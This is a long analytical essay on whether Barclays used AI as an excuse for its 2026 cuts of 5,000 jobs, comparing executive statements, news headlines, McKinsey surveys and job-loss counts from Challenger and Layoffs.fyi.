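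Moving people into other roles would do more for the 5,000. In *Barclays’ new head of AI has already attracted an anonymous complaint*, an article on a finance careers site, Butcher wrote that Bloomberg had reported Barclays planned to redeploy staff where possible. She gave no number, and quoted an anonymous reader who called the bank's "relocation carrot" a "joke". One anonymous reader is weak evidence, and "relocation" could mean a move to another city rather than to another role. If Barclays redeploys many of these people, it will have done part of what Graham asked.

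By "excuse", Graham could mean that the bank blames AI for jobs it cut for some other reason, or that AI did reduce the work but the bank chose to let people go when it could have retrained them. Her call for retraining fits the second meaning better, since it assumes that technology is changing the work. That complaint is about what an employer owes its staff, so Barclays would have to answer it whatever share of the 5,000 cuts AI caused.

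The first meaning is a factual claim, and it amounts to an accusation of AI washing, which is presenting job cuts made for other reasons as the result of AI. Against Barclays, the accusation needs three premises:

1. Barclays presented AI as a reason for the cuts.
2. AI was not the main reason.
3. Presenting AI as a reason served to make the cuts more acceptable.

Chief executive CS Venkatakrishnan's remark that AI was "the icing on the cake, not the cake" supports the second premise but weakens the first. A company using AI as an excuse would probably exaggerate its role. Reporters gave him an easy opportunity to do so when they asked him directly about AI and the job cuts, but he played down its role.

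### Did Barclays present AI as a reason?

In its quarterly report, Barclays presented AI as a reason for the cuts. The bank said it was seeking "organisational simplification and technology change efficiency driven by AI", according to *Barclays is latest to redirect spending toward AI* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News.

Banks commonly divide their technology budgets between running their existing systems and changing them, and "technology change" most likely refers only to the second part. Developers do much of that work. If that reading is right, the written reason is about the same people as finance director Anna Cross's remark that the bank needed fewer developers because of AI. The News International's phrase "AI-driven technological efficiencies" is probably a loose paraphrase of this passage that leaves out the word "change".

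Elsewhere in its results, Barclays described the same cuts without naming AI. *Barclays likely to cut about 5 pc of workforce in AI era* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS, quotes "technology-enabled FTE reductions". FTE means full-time equivalent, which also supports the view that the bank was counting posts rather than people.

Barclays gave AI much more prominence in some of its statements that day than in others. The statements are consistent if AI mattered a lot for developers and less elsewhere, because Cross was talking about developers and Venkatakrishnan about the whole bank. It is unlikely that Barclays was telling investors about savings from AI while reassuring staff and the public that AI was a minor matter, because both audiences seem to have heard both messages. Cross also discussed the developers with reporters, according to the Reuters article in Business Standard,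 and Venkatakrishnan probably made the icing remark to investors as well as to the press.

So the first premise is true only in a weak form. The bank's written statements and Cross's remarks presented AI as one reason among several. According to Norman's November article, Venkatakrishnan credited AI with the "bulk of efficiency gains", which would make it the main reason, but in the Guardian's fuller quotation he credited technology investment and simpler processes instead. The bank also named AI where it was a plausible cause. Coding tools had probably made many of the developer posts unnecessary, and the bank did not claim that AI had reduced branch staff.

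Unite's best evidence is that Barclays did not publish the number of developers it was cutting. The bank must have had at least a rough figure, which would have shown how much of the programme it was linking to AI. Without it, Reuters could call Cross's comments "one of the clearest signs yet" of AI reducing such jobs at a big bank, while a reader of the icing remark could conclude that AI hardly mattered. People could therefore overestimate AI's role without Barclays exaggerating it.

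### Was AI the main reason?

AI was probably not an excuse for the cuts, even though Barclays plainly made them to increase its profits. The bank said it wanted lower costs so that it could invest more, and it had promised shareholders higher returns. AI was one of the means of achieving this. A bank that replaces a developer with a coding tool to increase its profits has still cut that job because of AI. To show that AI was not the main reason, Unite would have to show that other means, such as simpler processes or fewer branch staff, made most of the cuts possible.

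The 2023 cuts, which Barclays made without today's AI, support the second premise. HRreview's *Barclays slashes 5,000 jobs* reports that they affected about 6% of a workforce of 84,000, a slightly larger share than the 2026 cuts. The bank's explanation was also similar. When it cut 900 jobs shortly before Christmas that year, a spokesman mentioned fewer "management layers" and better "technology and automation capabilities", The Irish News (2023) reported.

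Graham also objected in 2023, but on other grounds, saying that Barclays was "disgracefully cutting jobs to further boost its massive profits". She presumably also thinks that in 2026 the bank is using AI as an excuse to cut jobs for profit. That would explain her anger, but it does not support the second premise, for the reason above.

Carsten Maple, a Warwick professor and fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, told Newsweek that AI was starting to influence banks' decisions about jobs but did not explain all 5,000 cuts. His view lies between the union's and that of the more sensational headlines. But his statement would be true even if AI had caused 4,500 of the cuts, so it doesn't rule out AI as the main cause. He was also commenting from outside the bank, without figures of his own.

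Maple also said that people used to expect AI to replace mainly routine and entry-level work, but that it was increasingly automating specialist work too, including software development. He recommended looking at which activities AI can do instead of assuming that senior staff are safe. By that test, AI most plausibly explains the developer cuts at Barclays. Merging two departments can make a manager's post unnecessary without any AI.

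### Did naming AI make the cuts more acceptable?

This premise is the weakest, because a company might have sensible reasons to blame AI for job cuts. Blaming AI makes the cuts look inevitable, so staff and politicians blame technology rather than management. It can also persuade investors that the savings will last, because a company that has automated a job doesn't need to hire for it again when business improves. Some investors evidently wanted to know whether Barclays' savings would last. Cameron quotes a question raised on a financial podcast after the results, about whether the cuts were a permanent change or a "temporary band-aid to protect dividends".

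A motive that a company might have is not evidence that Barclays acted on it. The bank openly said it was trying to lower its costs, which is what AI was supposedly hiding. Its shareholders had been complaining about costs and would have welcomed the cuts whatever the stated reason. Citing AI didn't win over the union, and it gave Graham new grounds for criticism. The fall in the shares that day doesn't settle the question, because the bank had also reported poor results in bond trading. Proving intent would take evidence such as an internal discussion of how to present the cuts, and none has come to light.

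The evidence that employers in general increasingly mention AI is stronger than the evidence that they exaggerate its role. Bloomberg Government's *Companies Are Warming Up to Saying AI Is the Reason* (2025) gives several examples. The German airline Lufthansa told investors in September 2025 that it would cut 4,000 administrative jobs by the end of the decade, partly because of "the increased use of artificial intelligence". Weeks later the Dutch bank ING put nearly 1,000 jobs at risk, citing digitalisation and AI among the reasons. Both companies listed AI alongside other causes, much as Barclays did a year later. Bloomberg republished the article in February 2026, after the payments company Block announced 4,000 cuts, nearly half its staff, as a bet on AI.

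Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, part of the US central bank, studied how companies explain productivity improvements on calls with investors. Their *AI and Productivity* (2026) found that companies increasingly mention AI, even though its effects are not clear in data for the whole economy.

Exaggeration by companies could explain that gap, but so could real gains from AI at too few firms to move national figures. Higher productivity also doesn't have to mean job cuts, since a company can produce more with the staff it has. The finding is a reason to distrust a company that says only that AI has made it more efficient. It can't show whether a particular employer has used AI as an excuse, because that depends on what the employer would have done without AI.

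Barclays' hiring will be a better test of whether AI was an excuse than its executives' statements. If the bank advertises for similar developers in 2027, AI probably had not replaced the ones who left. If it keeps building as much software with fewer people, Cross's explanation will look right. Moving the same work to contractors would also reduce the staff count, so contractor numbers will matter too.

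### How headlines departed from the remark

Most headlines gave AI more prominence than Venkatakrishnan had. Euronews' *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs as it turns to AI* (2026) is typical. The table compares some of the headline wording with what the articles contained:

| Outlet or writer | Wording in the headline | What the article also reported |
|---|---|---|
| Business Standard | "AI-led cost drive" | The bank was using "technology such as" AI; no icing remark |
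| Norman, 22 October | "after banking on AI savings" | The icing remark and earlier technology investments |
| The News International | "as AI reshapes banking" | The aim of lowering costs to pay for investment |
| DIGIT | "Amid AI Expansion" | The icing remark and a broader modernisation |
| EconoTimes | "in Cost Drive" | AI, technology upgrades and changes to processes |

"AI-led" is the furthest from the remark, because it puts AI ahead of the factors that Venkatakrishnan had put first. Business Standard published its article nearly eleven hours after City AM printed the remark, so its editors had time to find it. "Amid" and "as" are more careful, since they mean only that two things happened together, but many readers will still assume that one caused the other. EconoTimes left AI out of its headline and came closest to the bank's own account.

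City AM apparently changed the headline of Norman's article after publishing it. The article's web address describes a profit that fell short because of the investment bank, which suggests the original headline did too. The article went up at 7:28 am, and by its last update at 8:46 am the headline was about job cuts and AI. The change would have suited Barclays if it wanted AI to distract attention from a disappointing quarter, but editors had their own reason to prefer the new headline, since more people care about AI and jobs than about income from bond trading.

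The Associated Press listed Barclays among companies whose job cuts were tied in some way to heavy spending on AI. Cutting staff to free up money for AI is different from replacing them with AI, though a company can do both. The phrases quoted by ABC News and IANS refer only to efficiency and "further investment in the business". Some of that investment will surely go to AI, but Barclays has not said how much, so the claim that it cut these jobs to pay for AI goes beyond what it announced.

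City AM also ran comments from Bill Borden, Microsoft's global head of financial services, alongside the Barclays news (Koopman, 2026, *Microsoft boss says AI will reshape banking jobs*). Borden said that "clearly there's going to be an impact on human capital" and that repetitive, manual tasks would disappear. He also thought that AI could create new roles and free junior analysts for more valuable work.

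Borden's comments are poor evidence about Barclays. He spoke at a Microsoft conference on 21 October, the day before the announcement. He talked mainly about junior bankers who review data and prepare presentations, while Barclays was cutting mostly support staff. Microsoft also sells AI to banks, so Borden had a commercial interest in telling them that AI would change their work.

### What other banks said

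Standard Chartered, a British bank that does most of its business in Asia, Africa and the Middle East, gave AI a much bigger role than Barclays did. In May 2026 it announced that it would cut more than 15% of the jobs in its corporate functions by 2030. Human resources, risk management and compliance would lose the most, according to GB News' *Major British bank to slash 7,800 jobs* (2026). The chief executive, Bill Winters, said "It's not cost-cutting" and that the bank was "replacing, in some cases, lower-value human capital" with the money it was investing. He also spoke of job "reductions in favour of machines", which would speed up as the bank used AI more.

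That article's headline shortened this to "it's replacement, not cost-cutting", leaving out "in some cases". Even with that qualification, Winters went much further than Barclays. Venkatakrishnan presented a cost programme in which AI played a part, while Winters said his was not simply a cost programme and described machines replacing people.

Winters' account is therefore more open to the charge of AI washing. Replacing a salary with something cheaper cuts costs, whatever else it achieves. At the same event, Standard Chartered announced a target of more than 15% for its return on tangible equity in 2028, up from a goal of more than 12% for 2026. Its shares rose 2.5% that afternoon in Hong Kong, but the new targets and a higher dividend could explain the rise even if the AI plans had no effect. The longer timetable supports Winters' account, because a bank cutting jobs up to 2030 can plan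 around AI that it has not yet installed, whereas Barclays had about ten weeks left to finish its cuts and had to rely mainly on what already worked.

Reports of Standard Chartered's total job cuts vary but do not really conflict. GB News gave around 7,800, Mawson more than 7,000 and Koopman almost 8,000, all consistent with 7,800. Cameron rounded the figure down to 7,000 and dated the announcement to September, four months late. The bank probably published only the percentage and left others to work out the number. If 7,800 is 15% of the staff in corporate functions, those functions had about 52,000 staff. "More than 15%" of 52,000 would make 7,800 a minimum.

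The same coverage mentions HSBC, another large British bank, but the evidence that AI led to its cuts is weaker. According to Cameron, Bloomberg reported that HSBC would cut around half of the management and specialist positions in its British wealth business, and 70% of the financial advisers, as part of "a broader push to use artificial intelligence". Bloomberg based at least some of this on people familiar with the plans. HSBC had not been quoted giving AI as the reason, so these cuts do not yet count as ones that the employer attributed to AI.

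NatWest is an even weaker example. In November Norman cited its job cuts as evidence of an "AI job squeeze" in banking, although about a quarter of them came from the sale of a business.

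## What McKinsey found about expected and actual job losses

In September 2026, the month before Barclays announced its cuts, the consulting firm McKinsey released a chart titled *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*. It showed that 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce the number of employees at their organisation within a year. In 2026, only 14% reported a reduction, and two-thirds reported little or no change. But the share expecting AI to reduce staff in the coming year rose to 39%.

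Mawson put these figures under the heading "Reality check" in her article on Barclays and its "icing on the cake" remark. How much readers can infer from them about one bank depends on what the surveys measured.

### The two surveys

The 2025 figure comes from *The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 1,993 people in 105 countries online between 25 June and 29 July 2025. The later figures come from *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June 2026. The chart's source line gives only the 2025 dates, evidently by mistake.

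The 2026 survey's respondents worked at all levels, but 72% of the 1,490 who answered a question about using AI in their own jobs were top executives or senior managers. These leaders should know whether their organisation has shrunk, but they may be less reliable about the reasons. About 36% of all respondents worked for organisations with more than $1bn in yearly revenue.

McKinsey asked about staff numbers only when a respondent's organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, which left 1,753 people in 2025 and 1,521 in 2026. A reduction meant that AI had lowered the organisation's total number of employees by 3% or more, and anything smaller counted as "little or no change". Reductions could come from not replacing people who left as well as from dismissals, so the term "job losses" in the chart's title is narrower than what McKinsey asked about.

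| Effect of AI on total staff over one year | Expected in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall of more than 20% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Fall of 11–20% | 8% | 4% | 10% |
| Fall of 3–10% | 20% | 8% | 26% |
| Little or no change | 43% | 66% | 43% |
| Rise of 3% or more | 13% | 8% | 10% |
| Don't know | 12% | 13% | 8% |

(Rounding explains why the three falls in the last column add up to 40% and not 39%.)

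Respondents also overestimated how often AI would increase staff, though by less than they overestimated cuts. In 2025, 13% expected an increase, and a year later 8% reported one.

Only 552 people, about a third of the 2026 respondents, took part in both surveys. Tinkoff and colleagues checked this group separately and found that its answers matched those of the whole sample, but they did not publish its percentages. Some of these people may have changed employers between the surveys, so their answers may describe different organisations. The gap between 32% and 14% is still far too large to be due to chance, which would usually produce a difference of a few points at most between samples of this size.

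Two other surveys found small effects so far. In S&P Global's survey, the share of private-sector firms reporting job losses from AI over the past twelve months was 5 percentage points higher than the share reporting gains. The equivalent gap in McKinsey's 2026 survey is 6 points. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 90% of senior executives surveyed at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years.

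That leaves fewer than 10% who saw any effect in three years, while 22% of McKinsey's respondents reported a rise or a fall in one year. Part of the difference is because 31% of the firms in the four-country survey did not use AI. Excluding them would raise that survey's figure to about 14% at most, still well below McKinsey's. McKinsey's respondents probably work at organisations where AI matters more than at the average firm.

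### Fewer firms, but not necessarily fewer jobs

McKinsey's percentages are all shares of respondents, not numbers of jobs. McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's share of the world economy but does not mention weighting them by employer size. A manager at a firm with 50 employees therefore counts as much as one in the same country at a bank with 93,000.

So the total number of jobs cut could have been higher than expected even if fewer firms than expected cut staff. For example, a group of 100 firms might include 90 with 100 employees each and 10 with 10,000 each. If every firm that makes cuts removes 5% of its staff, a small firm cuts 5 jobs and a large one cuts 500.

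| | Small firms cutting | Large firms cutting | All firms cutting | Jobs cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the firms expected | 30 | 2 | 32 | 1,150 |
| Outcome A | 8 | 6 | 14 | 3,040 |
| Outcome B | 14 | 0 | 14 | 70 |

Under both outcomes, a survey would find that 32% of firms had expected cuts and 14% had made them. Under outcome A, the firms cut more than two and a half times as many jobs as they had expected, and under outcome B, they cut about a sixteenth as many.

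The real result may lie somewhere between the two, but the surveys can't show where. Large organisations were more likely than small ones to expect AI to reduce their staff, according to Singla and colleagues. They have since been faster to scale up AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks. Among organisations with at least $1bn in revenue, the share scaling up agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while among smaller ones it stayed at about 22%. This makes something like outcome A more plausible, but the 2026 report does not split the 14% by employer size.

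Accounting for the size of the cuts gives a similar result. If cuts averaged the midpoint of each band, and 30% in the "more than 20%" band, respondents in 2025 expected cuts equal to 3.7% of staff at the average organisation. A year later, respondents reported cuts of 1.7%. The reported figure is a little under half the expected one, much like the fall from 32% to 14%. This calculation also counts every organisation equally, so it does not give the number of jobs either.

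Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by an average of only 0.7% over the next three years. Across the four countries, that is still about 1.75 million jobs.

### The forecast for the coming year

In 2026, 14% of respondents reported cuts, which is 0.44 times the 32% who had expected them. If the new forecast of 39% is wrong by the same ratio, about 17% will report cuts in 2027. If it is too high by the same 18 points, 21% will. Both figures are higher than 14%, so even if the new forecast is as far off as the last one, more organisations will be cutting staff because of AI.

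Neither estimate deserves much confidence, because both rely on a single earlier comparison and AI is changing quickly. An organisation that could not replace much work with the AI tools of 2025 may be able to with the tools of 2027, especially if it has spent those years learning to use AI.

Some of the people who predicted cuts in 2025 may also have been wrong only about the timing. If a company expected to cut staff by mid-2026 but did so that autumn, its forecast would look mistaken in the 2026 survey, and its cuts would not appear until the following year's survey. Such delays would push the next figure above 17%.

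There are also reasons to expect job losses to fall far short of expectations again. The share of respondents who said AI had affected their organisation's operating profit barely changed, from 39% in 2025 to 37% in 2026. One in five said running costs were limiting their use of AI. Respondents also seem to routinely expect more job losses than have happened so far. In 2025 McKinsey asked about individual business functions, such as software engineering and customer service. In the median function, 17% of respondents said AI had reduced staff over the past year, and 30% expected it to do so over the next.

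In McKinsey's *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million American workers in shrinking occupations may have to change jobs over the next decade, with a range of 6 million to 16 million. They expect much of the decline in areas such as office and administrative support, where Barclays was also cutting jobs. They also think the US economy could create more jobs than automation replaces.

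### McKinsey's interest in the result

McKinsey sells advice on AI, and two of the people behind the 2026 survey, Dan Tinkoff and Lieven Van der Veken, lead its AI business, QuantumBlack. McKinsey might therefore want AI to look powerful, so a finding that AI had led to fewer job cuts than expected may seem to go against its interests.

Tinkoff and colleagues conclude that the organisations most likely to make lasting financial gains are those that "transform their businesses, not just adopt AI tools". McKinsey sells help with such transformations, and disappointing results give companies as much reason to hire it as impressive ones. This is a reason to be more careful with the advice than with the percentages, which other surveys broadly support.

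McKinsey has also worked for Barclays. City AM's *Barclays calls in McKinsey to find savings in investment arm* reported in June 2025 that McKinsey consultants had spent six months looking for savings in the investment bank. According to Bloomberg's sources, they were checking for duplicated work and tasks the bank could automate. Such contracts are common. *Barclays engages McKinsey to help optimise investment banking division* (2025), an article on the trade site Consultancy.uk, notes that Barclays had hired Boston Consulting Group, a McKinsey competitor, two years earlier.

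No report connects this work with the 5,000 job cuts. It concerned the investment bank, where Barclays was reportedly considering up to 200 cuts, while most of the 2026 restructuring was in support functions. McKinsey may still have influenced how Barclays thinks about automation, so the two are not entirely independent sources.

McKinsey itself cut about 200 technology jobs in one week in November 2025 as it used AI to automate some positions, according to Bloomberg's *McKinsey Cuts About 200 Tech Jobs, Shifts More Roles to AI* (2025).

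### The "Reality check"

Mawson's article for ITWeb, a South African technology news site, quoted the icing remark, then covered job cuts at other companies and gave two running counts of cuts linked to AI. The last section, headed "Reality check", began with "However", which contrasted it with those counts. Mawson did not say whether McKinsey's finding confirmed or contradicted what the chief executive had said.

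Readers could still easily make the connection, because ITWeb's summary of the article put Barclays' expected savings and McKinsey's finding in the same sentence. According to a caption in the article, almost 40% of "companies" expected AI to reduce their staff, but the figure refers to respondents at organisations that already used AI.

Other writers used different evidence to put the Barclays cuts in context. Cameron cited a late-2025 warning by the investment bank Morgan Stanley that more than 200,000 European banking jobs could be at risk over five years. MarketWatch's *Why a global bank is slashing thousands of jobs* (2026) cited the Beige Book, a collection of reports from businesses that the US central bank publishes before its interest-rate meetings. In five of the central bank's twelve districts, some firms that had become more productive by investing in AI had let staff numbers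 fall as people left, delayed hiring or expected to create fewer jobs.

Neither article mentions McKinsey. The pairing of its finding with the icing remark appears to rest on Mawson's article alone.

The Beige Book also points to an effect that McKinsey's question would not capture. A company that planned to hire 100 people but hired none because of AI would belong under "little or no change", because its staff numbers have not fallen.

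### From the survey to one bank

Someone who wanted to use McKinsey's finding to support the icing remark could argue as follows:

1. In the year to mid-2026, few organisations reduced their staff because of AI.
2. Barclays is an organisation that uses AI.
3. Therefore AI probably played a small part in the cuts at Barclays.

The conclusion does not follow, because Barclays could be among the 14%. The survey would be a reasonable guide if nothing else were known about the bank, but Barclays has announced that it is cutting about 5% of its staff and has named AI as one of the reasons. That sets it apart from most of the organisations in the survey.

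The share of employers that are right when they cite AI as a reason for job cuts depends on how many cite it when it has not reduced their staff. Suppose 14 of 100 employers have made cuts because of AI, and 12 of them say so in public. If 4 of the other 86 also cite AI, 12 of the 16 that cite it, or 75%, are right. If 18 of the 86 cite it, 12 of 30, or 40%, are right. Both results are far above 14%, but all the numbers except the 14 are invented, and McKinsey did not ask what employers had said in public.

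McKinsey finished its survey on 8 June 2026, more than four months before Barclays announced the cuts on 22 October. About 1,000 jobs, or roughly 1% of the bank's staff, had gone by the end of June. McKinsey has not disclosed whether any Barclays managers took part, but one answering in May would probably have chosen "little or no change". The other 4,000 cuts fall in the period that the 39% forecast covers, so if Barclays belongs in either figure, it is more likely to be the forecast.

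Even then, it is unclear how Barclays should answer. Tinkoff and colleagues describe a change in the number of employees "as a result of AI" in their chart, but write in their text that AI "contributed to" an overall decline. Under the first wording, Barclays could report a reduction only if AI alone accounted for the loss of at least 3% of its 93,000 staff, or 2,790 jobs, which is 56% of the planned cuts. If AI caused 2,000 of the cuts, Barclays would count as an organisation where AI made little or no difference. Under the second wording, the bank could report a reduction of about 5% even if AI caused only a few hundred of the cuts, as long as its total staff fell by that much.

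The argument also confuses how many organisations AI had affected, which McKinsey measured, with how much AI mattered compared with other changes inside one bank, which is what the "icing" remark was about. AI could be a minor cause of cuts at every organisation, or the only cause at a few. Barclays' own account of its reasons, though incomplete, is better evidence about its cuts than any survey.

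Although 39% of managers expect AI to reduce their staff, that forecast does not show that AI is the main cause of the cuts at Barclays either.

### What the pairing does support

McKinsey's finding makes the icing remark more plausible, though it doesn't show that the remark is true. Two-thirds of respondents saw little or no effect from AI on staff numbers, and most did not report any effect on profit. A chief executive who says that AI has not yet produced most of his bank's savings is therefore describing a common situation.

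The finding is also a good reason not to treat Barclays as typical. Large job cuts make the news, while an organisation that adopts AI and keeps its staff usually doesn't. Someone who followed only announcements from companies like Barclays and Standard Chartered would probably guess that far more than 14% of organisations had cut staff because of AI.

A less prominent part of the 2026 survey is closer to the chief executive's point that AI depends on the underlying overhaul. Tinkoff and colleagues identified a small group of "high performers", who credited AI with at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit and said it had brought significant value. Nearly three-quarters of them said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned how they work because of AI, compared with a quarter of the other respondents. Tara Balakrishnan, who worked on the survey, wrote that the main limit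 was increasingly "the organization's ability to absorb change".

This fits the reading of the remark in which AI is the last layer. It could also explain why so few organisations had shrunk even though 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, since doing one task faster saves few jobs if the steps around it stay slow.

The evidence for this is not strong. There were only 92 high performers, and they judged both their own success and how much they had redesigned. The redesign may have made AI more useful to them, or organisations already benefiting from AI may have been more willing to reorganise around it. McKinsey also has more to gain from this finding than from any other part of the survey, because redesigning how companies work is one of the services it sells.

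## How counts of AI job losses treat a case like Barclays

McKinsey's surveys count organisations, but most news about AI and employment uses counts of jobs. One of the best known comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that employers pay to help laid-off staff find new work. Another comes from Layoffs.fyi, a website that mainly tracks layoffs at technology companies. Challenger almost certainly didn't count Barclays' 5,000 cuts as AI job losses. Neither count is designed to record AI as one reason among several.

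### How an announcement becomes a statistic

Each month Challenger adds up the job cuts that US-based employers announce and sorts them by the reason the employer gave. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) notes that the AI total therefore counts cuts that employers attributed to AI and doesn't independently measure what drove them.

The count also includes planned cuts, which may take years to carry out. When an employer gives a range or a timetable of several years, Challenger "records the announced figure", according to the notes in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026). CME Group, a financial exchange operator that describes the report for traders, warns that the report doesn't separate layoffs from posts that employers don't refill when someone leaves. The report also misses jobs that a company cuts in small batches over a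 long time.

In November 2026 Procter & Gamble, the consumer products company, said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. That month the consumer products industry announced 16,807 cuts, up from 2,304 a year earlier. The total for Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, rose from 1,380 to 15,790. Challenger probably counted most of the four-year plan in that single month. Some of those jobs may not be in the United States, because Challenger lists cuts under either the place of the layoff or the company's headquarters, depending on the announcement.

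With entries this large, the monthly figures for AI swing widely:

| 2026 | Cuts announced | Cuts attributed to AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| August | 52,881 | 3,462 | 7% |
| September | 43,281 | 3,961 | 9% |
| October | 43,994 | about 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

The October figure for AI comes from subtracting the running totals. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 中财网, puts November's count at more than 16 times October's, which is consistent with this figure.

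May and November together accounted for 42% of the year's job cuts attributed to AI. Revell (2026) reported for Fox Business, in *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month*, that AI was the leading reason in May for the third month in a row. By September it had fallen well behind market and economic conditions, though it still led for the year to date, with 120,136 of 573,195 cuts. Someone writing about Barclays in October could therefore have correctly called AI either the leading reason for American job cuts or the reason for fewer than one in ten, depending on the period counted.

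A fall in other cuts also raised AI's share for the year. Employers announced 41% fewer cuts in total than in the first eleven months of 2025, when the US government was cutting huge numbers of staff. The same 142,393 AI cuts would have been 12% of the 2025 total.

### Barclays under Challenger's rules

Barclays is based in London, so its worldwide programme should fall outside a count of US-based employers. Challenger, Gray & Christmas publish no explicit rule about foreign companies, but their location tables list only US states and the District of Columbia. Barclays also employs people in New York, and any cuts there could have been counted separately. CME Group says the data come from US state labour departments, which also receive mass-layoff notices from foreign-owned employers.

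Challenger's AI count for October was about 1,265. Barclays announced its cuts on 22 October, so the count would have been at least 5,000 if Challenger had attributed the whole programme to AI. Challenger could have filed the cuts under another reason, but the simpler explanation is that it left them out because Barclays is based in Britain.

If a British firm copied Challenger's method, its count would include Barclays. It would record 5,000 job cuts in October, because that was the announced figure, even though about 1,000 of those jobs had gone by the end of June. The count might well have missed those first 1,000 at the time, as small batches.

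The choice of reason would be harder. The reasons in Challenger's August table add up exactly to the total number of cuts, which means that each job appears under one reason only. At least four of the labels would suit Barclays:

| Label | US cuts, January to August 2026 | Why it would fit Barclays |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 116,175 | The bank named AI in its quarterly report |
| Restructuring | 73,649 | It was simplifying its organisation |
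| Cost-cutting | 35,873 | The cuts belonged to a programme to lower costs |
| Technological update (automation) | 1,353 | It credited years of investment in technology |

Venkatakrishnan said that technology investment and simpler processes had produced the bulk of Barclays' efficiency gains, yet the last row shows that Challenger filed only about one US job cut in 400 under automation other than AI. Ordinary software surely removes more jobs than that. Employers presumably describe such cuts as restructuring or cost-cutting, or now as AI. Because a count like this has almost no separate label for the changes Venkatakrishnan described, a clerk entering Barclays would probably have to choose between AI and a general word like "restructuring".

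If Barclays had said how many developers it was cutting because of AI, Challenger could have counted those jobs under AI and the rest under restructuring. Since it didn't, the practical choice is to count all 5,000 under AI or none.

### The wider definition at Layoffs.fyi

The AI tracker on Layoffs.fyi listed 93,217 employees laid off in 116 events by autumn 2026. It includes cuts that companies made to pay for investment in AI or because AI had disrupted their market.

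Both kinds go beyond replacement, in which AI takes over work that an employee used to do. A company that closes its events team to pay for computer chips has not replaced that team with AI. A translation agency that loses its customers to a free chatbot may lay off translators without using any AI itself. AI can still cause such cuts, but 93,217 overstates the number of people whose work AI now does.

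The wider definition makes it easier to include Barclays on weaker evidence. Some of the savings will presumably pay for AI, which might be enough for the tracker even if AI had replaced nobody at the bank. However, the tracker concentrates on technology companies and may not list a bank. If it did include the programme at the announced figure, the Barclays cuts would be about six times the size of the average event and would raise the tracker's total by 5%.

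### Why a yes-or-no label cannot record icing

The icing remark describes a matter of degree, or of the order in which a bank installs its technology. A label can only include a job cut or exclude it. Depending on the rule, the same announcement produces very different entries:

| Rule for counting AI job losses | Entry for Barclays |
|---|---|
| All announced cuts, if the employer names AI at all | 5,000 |
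| All announced cuts, if the employer names AI as the main reason | 0 |
| Only jobs that the employer specifically links to AI | The number of developers, which is unpublished |
| Jobs already gone, if the employer names AI at all | About 1,000 by the end of June, with no later figure |

An error about one bank may not be offset by opposite errors about other employers, because whoever applies the rule will tend to treat similar announcements alike. If ten companies each cut 5,000 jobs and name AI as one reason among several, and AI caused 1,200 of the cuts at each, the true total is 12,000. The first rule in the table gives 50,000 and the second gives zero. Adding more companies of the same kind makes the error larger.

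Challenger has one label for uncertain cases, "Technological Update (possibly AI)", under which it counted 12 job cuts in the first eight months of 2026. Even this label wouldn't suit Barclays, because AI was clearly involved at the bank and only the extent is uncertain. A better method would record main and contributing reasons separately and publish a total for each. Barclays' 5,000 cuts would then be included in the total for AI as a contributing reason but not in the total for AI as the main reason, which roughly matches what the bank said.

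### How AI can lead the count when few organisations report cuts

Employers cited AI for 21% of the US job cuts announced in 2026, according to Challenger, more than any other reason. In McKinsey's survey, only 14% of respondents said AI had reduced their organisation's staff. These findings don't conflict, because the percentages have different denominators. McKinsey's figure is a share of all respondents, including those whose organisations cut nobody, and such employers don't affect Challenger's share of announced cuts.

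AI's place at the top of the list also depends on how Challenger groups the other reasons. Nearly four-fifths of the cuts had other stated reasons, which Challenger divides among about 25 labels. Through August, it counted 116,175 cuts under AI and 105,335 under market and economic conditions. If the cuts labeled as falling demand and financial losses are added to economic conditions, that total rises to 117,431 and AI drops to second place.

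A few large employers can also dominate a count of jobs, but not a survey like McKinsey's. Layoffs.fyi counted 93,217 employees in 116 layoff events, an average of about 800 per event. If Challenger's AI cuts came in batches of the same average size, fewer than 180 announcements would account for all 142,393, in a country with millions of employers.

By comparison, 14% of McKinsey's sample of some 1,500 is about 210 people, so the survey may have found more organisations with AI-related reductions than Challenger found in the whole United States in eleven months. Most of the reductions in the survey were probably too small or too gradual to announce, or happened in other countries. If anything, the survey suggests that the job counts miss many small cases rather than exaggerate, though respondents may also credit AI more freely in an anonymous survey than their employers do in public.

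The places, periods and thresholds also differ. McKinsey's respondents were in many countries and described the year to mid-2026. A company with 300,000 employees could cut 6,000 jobs (2%) because of AI and still fall under "little or no change". Challenger would count all 6,000 on the day of the announcement, even if nobody was due to leave until 2029.

### Evidence that does not depend on stated reasons

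Official unemployment records show no wave of layoffs. In the week to 26 September 2026, 197,000 Americans made a first claim for unemployment benefit, close to the lowest level since 1969, according to 李 in *美国9月企业裁员人数创四年同期新低，但招聘意愿降至十五年同期低谷*. That week's claims outnumbered the job cuts that employers attributed to AI in eleven months of announcements. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that there were narratives of AI replacing workers en masse but "we are not seeing that in the labor data".

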